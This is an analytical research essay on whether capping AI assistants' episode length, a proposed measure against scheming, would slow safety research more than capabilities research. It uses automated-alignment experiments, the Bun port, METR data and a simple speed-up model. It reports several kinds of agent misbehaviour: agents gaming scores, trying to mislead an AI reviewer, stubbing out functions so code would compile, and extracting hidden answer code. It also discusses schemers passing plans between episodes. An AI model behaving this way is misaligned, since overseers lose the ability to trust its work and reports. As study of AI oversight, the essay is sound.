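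The study covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, hallucination and reward hacking. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods so far, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. Each attempt was a new session that began with a file recording the agent's earlier attempts and scores.

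Chen and colleagues' experiment came close to imposing an episode limit, though they weren't testing one. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure. Even if all five agents worked for the full 48 hours, each method took an average of about 1.6 agent-hours, so a two-hour cap on sessions would probably have changed very little. The experiment does not test a cap on training episodes, because the agents used a model that Anthropic had already trained. A model trained only on short episodes might have done worse.

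The agents improved scores on all ten failures, and for each failure the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and they could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

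The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not see a score and try again, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can produce many promising methods than that their ideas are better than people's. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

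Under these conditions, safety work seems to split into short pieces much as engineering does. Each attempt produces a numerical result, the notes can be brief, and a bad idea wastes an hour or two. Sharing notes also seemed to help. Agents working on sycophancy achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

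People had already done much of the work that is hardest to divide into short pieces. Other researchers had built the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues vetted each candidate benchmark by reading about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses. They checked that the answers were correct and that the test provoked the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

They also had to decide what counted as the same failure. A model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone told it to, and a fix for one kind of lying can't be fairly tested on the other. They needed more than one benchmark for each failure, because methods that improved the score on only one benchmark did not generalise.

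Each benchmark in the experiment had to finish in about 30 minutes, and a shorter version was used if the full one could not. This made the experiment practical, but it meant the agents worked only on safety problems that fit easily into short episodes.

Interpreting the scores also took care. The agents' methods had to pass a check that the model had not become significantly less capable. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The check rules out a collapse in ability, but someone who read only "capability check passed" in a handover note would think it showed much more.

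Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and say the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing. Agents working on these failures have no score to improve, whether their episodes are long or short.

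### Turning alignment problems into scores

Some people in the field go further than Wehner's advice about scores and tell researchers to first try turning an alignment problem into one with a score. Anthropic has done this with the problem of supervising an AI that is more capable than its overseers. It had Claude look for ways that weak AI models could supervise the training of stronger ones, with the weak models standing in for people.

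The same approach could work for many smaller questions. Suppose a researcher suspects that certain training tasks make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The researcher could spend a few hours deciding what would count as misbehaviour, and agents could then build and test hundreds of training tasks. Building and testing each task would fit into a short episode, so a limit on episode length would hinder this project very little.

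An agent may raise its score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it made training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of them became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder could do more damage.

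The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported agents taking extraordinary measures to reach an objective, according to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Partly for this reason, Arcadia Impact's alignment team has begun logging and analysing its own automated research runs. Researchers can also keep the final test data out of the agent's reach, and plant tempting chances to cheat to see whether the agent takes them.

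Better security would not fix a poorly chosen score. Weak models teaching strong ones may be a misleading analogy for people supervising a superintelligence. If so, an agent could honestly improve the score for months without making anyone safer.

### Tests that last longer than the limit

The safety tests in the Anthropic experiment were short. Besides the 30-minute benchmarks, the agents' best methods faced Petri audits of one, three or five conversation turns. Chen and colleagues expect short tests to become a problem, because harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and observing them reliably may take many long runs. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where they think feedback is easier to get. Their concern is the length of tests rather than limits on assistants, but such limits could make the problem worse.

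If the limit applies only to the assistant, the assistant can start a long safety test in one episode and examine the result in a later one, as it could with a long capability test. It is also practical to review the test's record in parts, since the program that searched the Anthropic agents' transcripts for cheating already processed each one that way.

If the limit also covers the model that the assistant is testing, some tests become impossible. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has a practice network where a model must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A model working five times as fast would need four hours, so a two-hour limit would stop it around the sixteenth step if the steps took equal time, and the testers would not know whether it could have finished. The same limit would cut off the longest tasks METR uses to measure time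 horizons.

The testers could let the model continue in a new episode from its own notes. This is arguably the right test if the developer will only ever use the model in short episodes. But dangerous capability tests are partly meant to show what somebody could do with a model after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards, and that person would not keep to short episodes. A test that did might make the model look safer than it is.

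The simplest solution is to exempt tests from the rule. Carlsmith worries about long episodes mainly because of what training rewards, and a model that receives no reward for a test learns nothing from it. The developer would still have to contain the model, because a long test gives it more time to carry out a plan of its own. If the developer used the results to choose which version of a model to keep, many rounds of selection would also create some pressure towards long-term goals, much as training on long episodes would.

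## Whether capabilities engineering can be done in short pieces

Engineers can often tell what work is left without relying on anyone's notes. Suppose an AI assistant is rewriting the program that feeds data to a model during training, and the team has 400 automatic tests for it. When the assistant's two hours run out, 310 tests pass. The next assistant can run the tests, see which 90 fail, and start on one. If the first assistant wrote that it had finished the file reader but a file-reader test fails, the second will know within a minute that the note is wrong.

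The second assistant can also read the code itself. Engineers normally keep every earlier version, so the assistant can undo a bad change without knowing why it was made. In the definition project, the reason for rejecting a definition was lost unless somebody had written it down.

But tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for, and they reveal little about why the designers built a program the way they did. A very large software project from May 2026 shows both the method and its gaps.

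### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner wanted the change because Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, while Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes. He thought three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents, which ran mostly on an early version of Claude Fable 5, took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

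Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and put the answers in a table. All the later agents worked from these two documents. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that keep launching agents to work through a list. Typically one agent did a job, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The list was first files to translate, then about 16,000 compiler errors, which up to 64 agents worked on at once, and then failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

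The individual jobs seem to have been short, though he wasn't testing a limit on episode length. The average file had about 370 lines. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or roughly 20 per agent, and at that rate one agent would have written an average file in less than 20 minutes.

Starting fresh may even have helped. Sumner thinks an agent that wrote some code is biased towards accepting it, so the reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. One reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled without errors, would release a block of memory while another library was still using it.

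The lists were less reliable when agents could shorten them without doing the work. Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, and some agents removed errors by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

The finished program still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Bun's team has fixed them all. One came from a failed handover. An agent needed a number for the size of a storage block, put in 64 as a placeholder, and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, which was originally 2,048. Nobody replaced the placeholder, and the tests still passed, but some users' projects had too many files for the smaller blocks and crashed.

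Anthropic makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product. There is some outside evidence that the rewrite works. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found signs in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was running the new version. Anthropic also reports that individual developers at the company moved ten code packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines each, to new languages within a month.

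However, translation is an unusually favourable case because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong, so one person kept the whole project in mind even though each agent worked only briefly.

A developer with a short-episode limit would have to decide whether a workflow that launches fresh agents for a day counts as one episode. If it does, the limit would forbid Sumner's method. If each agent counts as a separate episode, dozens of agents could pass work to one another through files for 11 days, and in principle they could also pass along a plan of their own.

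### How long each piece needs to be

The Bun port was a large project but not a long task by METR's definition. METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

In an online discussion of very large software tasks that are easy to check, one participant suggested measuring a task by the shortest time limit per person under which it could still be completed, with any number of people available. The participant guessed that this limit might be a few days or a week for many of these tasks, even if the usual measure gave months or a year. They expected splitting the work this way to slow it down far less than in experiments with very short turns and harder problems, such as Ought's.

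The other participant thought this was reasonably likely. They added that AI systems might soon become especially good at working in pieces, since they can already understand the state of a complex project extremely well from a clear written description. They also suggested capping the total labour at about 100 times the usual amount, which would still let a project divided this way use far more labour than one person would.

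T is close to the length that a limit on AI episodes would have to allow, although the discussion wasn't about such limits. If T is between three and five working days, an AI working five times as fast as a person would need about five to eight hours. A two-hour limit would then be too short for the best way of dividing the project, while an eight-hour limit would hinder the work little. This is a rough guide, because the guess about T and the AI's speed are both uncertain.

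### An accidental test of restarts

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives some evidence of how restarts affect a longer project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. A software bug kept crashing the agents' sessions, so the researchers made the software start a new session after each crash, with a short summary of the error and a pointer to the project files.

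The agents were restarted 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other. Every restart lost some context, but the researchers don't think this changed their results, since the two runs failed in the same ways. The agents still did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

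The comparison is weak evidence. The runs had different questions and different reviewers, and both papers were so poor that the restarts could hardly have made them worse. The fourteen restarts in six days were also about ten hours apart on average, whereas a two-hour limit would have caused about seventy restarts. Still, it seems significant that the engineering survived, because the agents had to rebuild their understanding from files after unplanned restarts. Under a planned limit, they could at least have written their notes first.

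### Training runs and whole-system bugs

Some engineering work is harder to hand from one assistant to the next. Training a large model can take weeks, but one assistant can start the run and others can check on it in later episodes, as they can with a long test.

Short episodes make it harder to diagnose a training run that goes wrong slowly. Suppose the model's error begins to rise in the third week. The cause might be a faulty machine, a batch of bad data from the second week, or a setting that someone changed on the first day. A new assistant can load the full record of measurements, but it may not know why the team changed the setting, or that an earlier assistant saw the same pattern and had a good reason to ignore it. A wrong guess could waste days of computing, whereas a failed test of ordinary code usually wastes minutes.

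METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A list of failing tests is much less useful here, because twenty failures may have one cause and an earlier assistant may have already tried and abandoned the obvious fix.

Sumner's project had a problem of this kind. He wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that would compile separately, but many had circular dependencies. He had one workflow decide where each tangled piece of code should go and record the decisions, and another carry them out. The written decisions turned a problem with the whole program into a list of small jobs. The 16,000 compiler errors appeared only after that.

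In another case, about two minutes after Sumner started the translation of all the files, agents sharing one copy of the code began setting aside and erasing one another's work. An agent responsible for a single file would have had trouble working out why its changes had vanished, but Sumner, who was watching all the agents, saw what had happened.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers engineering tasks that agents did inside the company and estimates each task's length by how long a person would need. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In a November follow-up, OpenAI reported that from March to October the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. OpenAI warned that part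 of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

The kind of work made a large difference to the November results:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
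| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They measure success, not how well the work divides into short pieces, but the two may be related. Monitoring a run is a series of similar checks, while code for serving models has to work with a lot of other software and hardware. Serving code has the lowest success rate in the table, even though engineers can test whether it is fast and correct. So not all capabilities engineering is as easy a case as the Bun port might suggest.

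When a person steps in to help an agent, the work already pauses and the person remembers what came before, which makes it easier to end one episode and start another. But someone correcting an agent halfway through a task also relies on the agent remembering the first half. A time limit may not affect most of these tasks, because a job that takes a person four to eight hours would take an AI working at five times human speed less than two hours, not counting time spent waiting for experiments.

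Total agent use is limited evidence of whether capabilities engineering can be done in short pieces, because it doesn't measure how long each agent runs. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, or about 46 hours. That could mean four agents running for about eleven hours each or 23 agents running for two, and a two-hour limit would affect the first arrangement much more.

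### Choosing what to try

The original authors rejected both papers in the six-day experiment, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, and to conclusions that didn't follow. For instance, one agent was looking for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help.

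The agents weren't short of time. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed course, although it had 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped much. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

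This suggests that a short-episode limit would currently take little away from this part of the work, because agents couldn't do it well even with six days. Fresh starts are also unlikely to fix the problem by themselves. The agents could have launched helpers that knew nothing about the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to start again. A limit would force a new start every two hours, but if the notes recorded that the team was now writing a paper about a negative result, the next agent would probably carry on writing it. Kirgis and colleagues also mention an Epoch AI experiment in which models kept notes on the lessons they learned from a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts.

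People still supply most of the ideas in capabilities research too. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas for two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae, pre-training researchers attributed all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring attributed all the ideas they named for both models to people. Such conversations with Codex probably fit within a short episode, so the limit might leave much of this help intact.

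It is also unclear how long people will keep this advantage. An OpenAI pre-training researcher said they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

### Whether measurement is slowing progress

Shah expects capabilities researchers to run out of short tests that distinguish better models from worse ones. METR's experience looks like an early case. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's task suite in spring 2026, when only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for that model was at least 16 hours, compared with about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released the previous August.

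But task length accounts for only part of the difficulty. METR runs each task six times, and the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. An evaluation actually takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check for cheating. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

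For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR used five tasks over ten business days. One was a contest to train a small language model efficiently, and another tested judgement of conceptual arguments. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It included tasks far longer than those in the old suite and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also enlarged its suite in January, so evaluators can extend their tests, though each extension takes work.

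The available indices don't show the slowdown we would expect if measurement were already holding back capabilities research. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen at a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian report.

METR also studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but was very uncertain about that figure. METR saw no evidence that major obstacles would arise in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about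 possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

The speed-up is also harder to see from outside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a steady rate of progress apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include the company's unreleased models.

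These results count against the idea that slow measurement has already held capabilities research back, but they are a weak test of Shah's prediction. METR notes that the index it used measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. If researchers could no longer improve models' performance on month-long projects with no clear score, an index of checkable tasks might still keep rising for some time.

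METR's November update found that progress on checkable tasks continued exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of both safety and capabilities research, so this weakness affects both fields.

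### Time horizons and episode length

METR measures the length of a task by the time it takes skilled people. It fits a curve that predicts a model's success from that time, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. On METR's original chart, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. For more recent models, the doubling time is about four months. Because horizons are in human time, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI needs 16-hour episodes. A model working at five times human speed would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours, so a two-hour limit would interrupt it once.

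METR also does not interrupt its agents, so a time horizon does not measure how much interruptions hurt. METR's tasks do tend to be the kind that interruptions should hurt most, because it leaves out work that is trivial to split up. A long horizon could therefore overstate how much interruptions would hurt an ordinary project like the Bun port.

In another respect the tasks resemble short episodes, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or contractor could do in two hours without knowing the project. An assistant starting a new episode is in much the same position. Rising time horizons therefore suggest that an assistant can do more in a single episode than it used to, provided that somebody has specified the job well. They are much weaker evidence about work that depends on knowledge of one company's code built up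 over months.

How long a task takes people is also only a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Stopping an agent after two hours would make no difference on a task it can't do in any amount of time.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's figures greatly overstate what agents can do on real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's November results support at least the first claim. Its agents succeeded without help on slightly under half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on the company's own work may be only a few hours. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different tasks and ways of judging success.

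If OpenAI's figures are the better guide to capabilities engineering, most of the jobs that agents now finish alone would fit within a two-hour limit at the speeds METR describes. The limit would mainly affect larger projects that people assemble from many such jobs, though it would affect more individual jobs as agents learn to handle longer ones.

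## How lost AI labour becomes lost progress in each field

Losing the same amount of AI help can slow one field badly and barely affect another. The effect depends on how much of the work AI was doing beforehand, and on whether the field was short of labour or of something else, such as computing power. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this, but it does not estimate what a short-episode limit would do.

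### A simple model

Suppose a project would take people 100 hours. AI assistants take over 80 hours of the work and do it at ten times human speed, so their part takes 8 hours. People do the other 20. The project now takes 28 hours, which makes it about 3.57 times as fast. In general, if AI takes on a share p of a field's labour and works at a times human speed:

speed-up S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/a)

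Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs if they speed up only part of it.

A short-episode limit would lower p, because people would have to take back the jobs that assistants can't do in pieces. It would also lower a, because assistants would spend part of each episode picking up the previous one's work. If a handover costs c hours and an episode lasts H hours:

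speed under the limit = a × (1 − c/H)

Time spent on handovers reduces the project's speed-up surprisingly little. If an assistant needs ten minutes to catch up at the start of each two-hour episode, its speed falls from 10 to about 9.2, and the project's speed-up falls only from 3.57 to 3.48. Even if handovers used up half of every episode, the speed-up would still be 2.78, because most of the 28 hours were human hours. But if handovers lose so much understanding that people have to take back a quarter of the AI's work, p falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the speed-up drops to 2.17.

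Slowing the assistants causes a larger loss when AI does nearly all the work. At p = 0.98, halving their speed cuts the overall speed-up from about 8.5 to 4.6, because so little human work remains that the assistants' work takes up most of the total time.

### What each field would keep

If capabilities research is the field just described, where p falls from 0.8 to 0.6, its speed-up falls from 3.57 to 2.17, which is 61% of the original.

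If AI does 30% of the labour in safety research and the limit cuts this to 10%, the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.10, so safety research keeps 80% of its speed. It gains ground on capabilities research despite losing two-thirds of its AI labour, because the limit slows a field less when AI contributes little to it.

If AI does 80% of the labour in safety research and the limit cuts this to 30%, the speed-up from AI falls from 3.57 to 1.37, so safety research keeps only 38% of its earlier speed. The two fields were equally fast before the limit, but afterwards capabilities research is about 1.6 times as fast as safety research.

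Each percentage point of labour that moves from AI back to people adds 0.9 hours to a project that would take people 100 hours without AI. Losing 20 points therefore adds 18 hours, which is a large delay for a project that took 28 hours with AI and a modest one for a project that took 73. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that AI works ten times as fast as people (a = 10). At five times human speed, capabilities research would keep 69% of its progress. Safety research would keep 83% if AI's share of the labour fell from 30% to 10%, or 47% if it fell from 80% to 30%.

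The right numbers probably depend on the kind of safety research. Conceptual alignment work looks more like the field that AI barely helps. Work with a good measure of success, like the Anthropic agents' attempts to reduce alignment failures, looks more like the field where AI does most of the labour. But a limit would probably take much less than 50 points from it, because the attempts were already short. A limit would slow safety research most where AI does much of the work in long, connected runs. Open-ended technical work may be moving towards this.

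Existing estimates of current speed-ups don't separate safety from capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. With a = 10, a speed-up of 1.4 corresponds to AI doing about 32% of the labour, and a speed-up of 4 to about 83%. This range covers both of the starting points above, so we can't use it to determine which applies to safety research.

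Economists have built fuller versions of this model. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Better technology shrinks the human-only share, which roughly corresponds to raising p, and gets more research out of each unit of computing power, which roughly corresponds to raising a. The model doesn't include episodes, but by analogy a short-episode limit would be mostly like using a less capable AI and only slightly like using a slower one.

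### Being ready in time

Comparing the speeds of alignment and capabilities research leaves out how much work each field still has to do, as Griffin notes in a footnote to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. There is no fixed way to convert alignment progress into capabilities progress, so asking whether one goes "as fast as" the other is imprecise. The important question is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches it.

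If capabilities researchers would need ten years to reach some dangerous level without AI, the speed-ups above would get them there in 2.8 years without the limit and 4.6 years with it. The table shows when safety researchers would be ready, using invented amounts of work.

| Safety work needed, at human speed | AI's share of safety labour | Ready without the limit | Ready with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
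| 4 years | 30%, falling to 10% | 6 weeks late | almost a year early |
| 4 years | 80%, falling to 30% | 20 months early | 20 months early |
| 7 years | 80%, falling to 30% | 10 months early | 6 months late |

In the middle row, safety research loses far more of its speed than capabilities research, but this doesn't change the outcome, because the limit delays both fields by 1.8 years and safety researchers had time to spare. When safety researchers have seven years of work to do, the same loss of speed changes the outcome.

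Even if the limit slows safety research more than capabilities research, it does not necessarily make the world less safe. That also depends on how close the race is, which nobody knows. Griffin adds that if AI capabilities rise very quickly, researchers may be either ready or unready, with little in between.

### When the work is waiting for computers

The model assumes that labour is the only thing that takes time. A lot of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run, and an extra assistant doesn't make them run faster. If a field is short of computing power and has plenty of labour, taking some of the labour away should slow its progress less.

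In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner scored his ten research areas on whether progress is limited mainly by labour (a high score) or by computing power (a low score). The scores average about 8.1 for the five safety areas and 4.5 for the five capabilities areas. Every safety area scored higher than every capabilities area, although agent scaffolding (6.62) came close to scalable oversight (6.75). Alignment theory scored the maximum of 10, and pre-training algorithms scored lowest, at 2.12. The ratings are rough, but the direction is plausible, since a theorist needs almost no computing power and someone testing a pre-training method may need a great deal.

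To add this to the model, suppose that waiting for experiments takes up half the time in a capabilities project and a tenth of the time in a safety project, and that AI can't shorten the wait.

| Field | AI's share of labour | Speed-up kept, labour only | Speed-up kept, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 80%, falling to 60% | 61% | 88% |
| Safety | 30%, falling to 10% | 80% | 82% |
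| Safety | 80%, falling to 30% | 38% | 46% |

Once waiting is taken into account, safety research loses slightly more progress than capabilities research, even when AI was doing only 30% of safety labour. This seems to be the best quantitative reason to think that safety research would lose more, and it doesn't depend on safety research being harder to divide into short episodes.

But the result depends on the wait being fixed. Wehner noted that extra labour might also help researchers use their computing power better, for example by designing more informative experiments. An assistant that finds a way to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment has replaced computing power with labour.

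### Whether labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far AI companies can substitute between labour and research computing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other; if it is below 1, they are complements. At 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

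One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and produced two incompatible estimates of how easily computing and research staff substitute for each other. Comparing staff with total research computing gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Computing had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee, as they would if the two were substitutes.

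The other version accounted for the growth in model size. An experiment large enough to be useful for studying a 2019 model may be too small to reveal much about a 2024 one. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. On this measure, labour and experiments are almost perfect complements.

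They don't know which version is right, and the data are weak. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company had always spent one-third as much on research computing as on training. That assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

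Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing on experiments and only 10% on the final training runs of released models. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. A wrong ratio would not by itself distort Whitfill and Wu's estimates if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over the years could.

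If the higher elasticity is right, the limit would slow capabilities research by roughly as much as the labour-only model predicts, and a company could recover some of the loss by buying more chips. If the lower one is right, much of the AI labour in capabilities research may be adding little, because too few experiments can be run to make use of it, and losing that labour would do little to slow progress. But a company that already had enough chips to keep its assistants busy would have some idle chips under the limit, and its loss would be worse if labour and chips were strict complements.

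To get a better answer, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and experimental computing, which would be expensive, or different amounts of AI labour, which would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Capping episode length for a random half of the teams would be one way to vary AI labour, and it would directly measure how much the limit slows progress.

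AI assistants also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. No company has published the share itself. If it is now substantial, a limit that idled some assistants would free chips for experiments. This would probably help capabilities teams more than conceptual alignment researchers, who run few experiments.

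### Losses that build up

Capabilities research produces the next generation of assistants, so a limit that slows it this year also leaves both fields with weaker assistants next year. The model so far omits this effect because it treats the speed of each field as fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. On their very rough calibration, each point gained on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They get about 9% per point by taking Anthropic's fourfold estimate at face value and spreading it over the 16 points its models had gained since early 2025. So the loop doesn't yet seem strong enough, but they think it has been getting stronger.

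A limit would weaken the loop. If Anthropic's staff kept 61% of their fourfold gain, as capabilities research does in the labour-only model, the gain would be about 2.4-fold and the return about 6% per point. This calculation is far too rough to be an estimate, but it suggests that the limit's effect on capabilities could grow over time. If the loop were close to the threshold, even a modest loss of productivity might stop capabilities research from accelerating by itself.

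Slower capabilities progress would give safety researchers more time but less capable assistants. Conceptual alignment researchers, who gain least from AI now, might be better off overall, but they would be worse off if the next generation of assistants were the first to be good at conceptual work.

### Exempting safety research

A developer could apply the limit to capabilities teams and exempt safety teams. In the model, safety research would then keep its whole speed-up while capabilities research slowed down, so safety would gain relative to capabilities whatever share of safety work AI was doing. Wehner proposed similar but milder measures, such as using each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and setting aside a fixed share of a company's computing power for automated safety research.

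But an exemption would put long-running assistants in safety research, where Wehner thinks schemers would do most of their damage. Somebody would also have to decide which work counts as safety research. Shah thinks ordinary alignment research looks very similar to capabilities research, and a team improving a model's honesty may also be making it a better product.

If the limit covers training, the developer would have to train a separate model on long episodes to exempt its safety teams, and capabilities teams would soon want to use that model too. A less risky exemption might cover only use, letting safety teams run the same short-episode model in sessions lasting days. Like an exemption for long tests, this would leave training unchanged but give the model more time to carry out a plan of its own. The model might also not be very good at tasks longer than any it had trained on.

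### Rivals that ignore the limit

In the timing example, the limit helped by delaying the dangerous capability from 2.8 years to 4.6 years. If only one company adopts the limit, an equally advanced rival still reaches that capability in 2.8 years.

Suppose the cautious company also does most of the safety research, and has four years of it to do at human speed. If AI's share of that work falls from 80% to 30%, the company finishes after 2.9 years instead of 1.1, which makes it six weeks late instead of 20 months early. If the share falls from 30% to 10%, it finishes ten months late instead of six weeks late. When a rival sets the date, the limit delays safety research and nothing else. The only justification for the limit would then be that it prevents scheming in the company's own assistants. Exempting safety teams looks more attractive in this case because it would avoid the delay, but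 it would also give up much of the protection.

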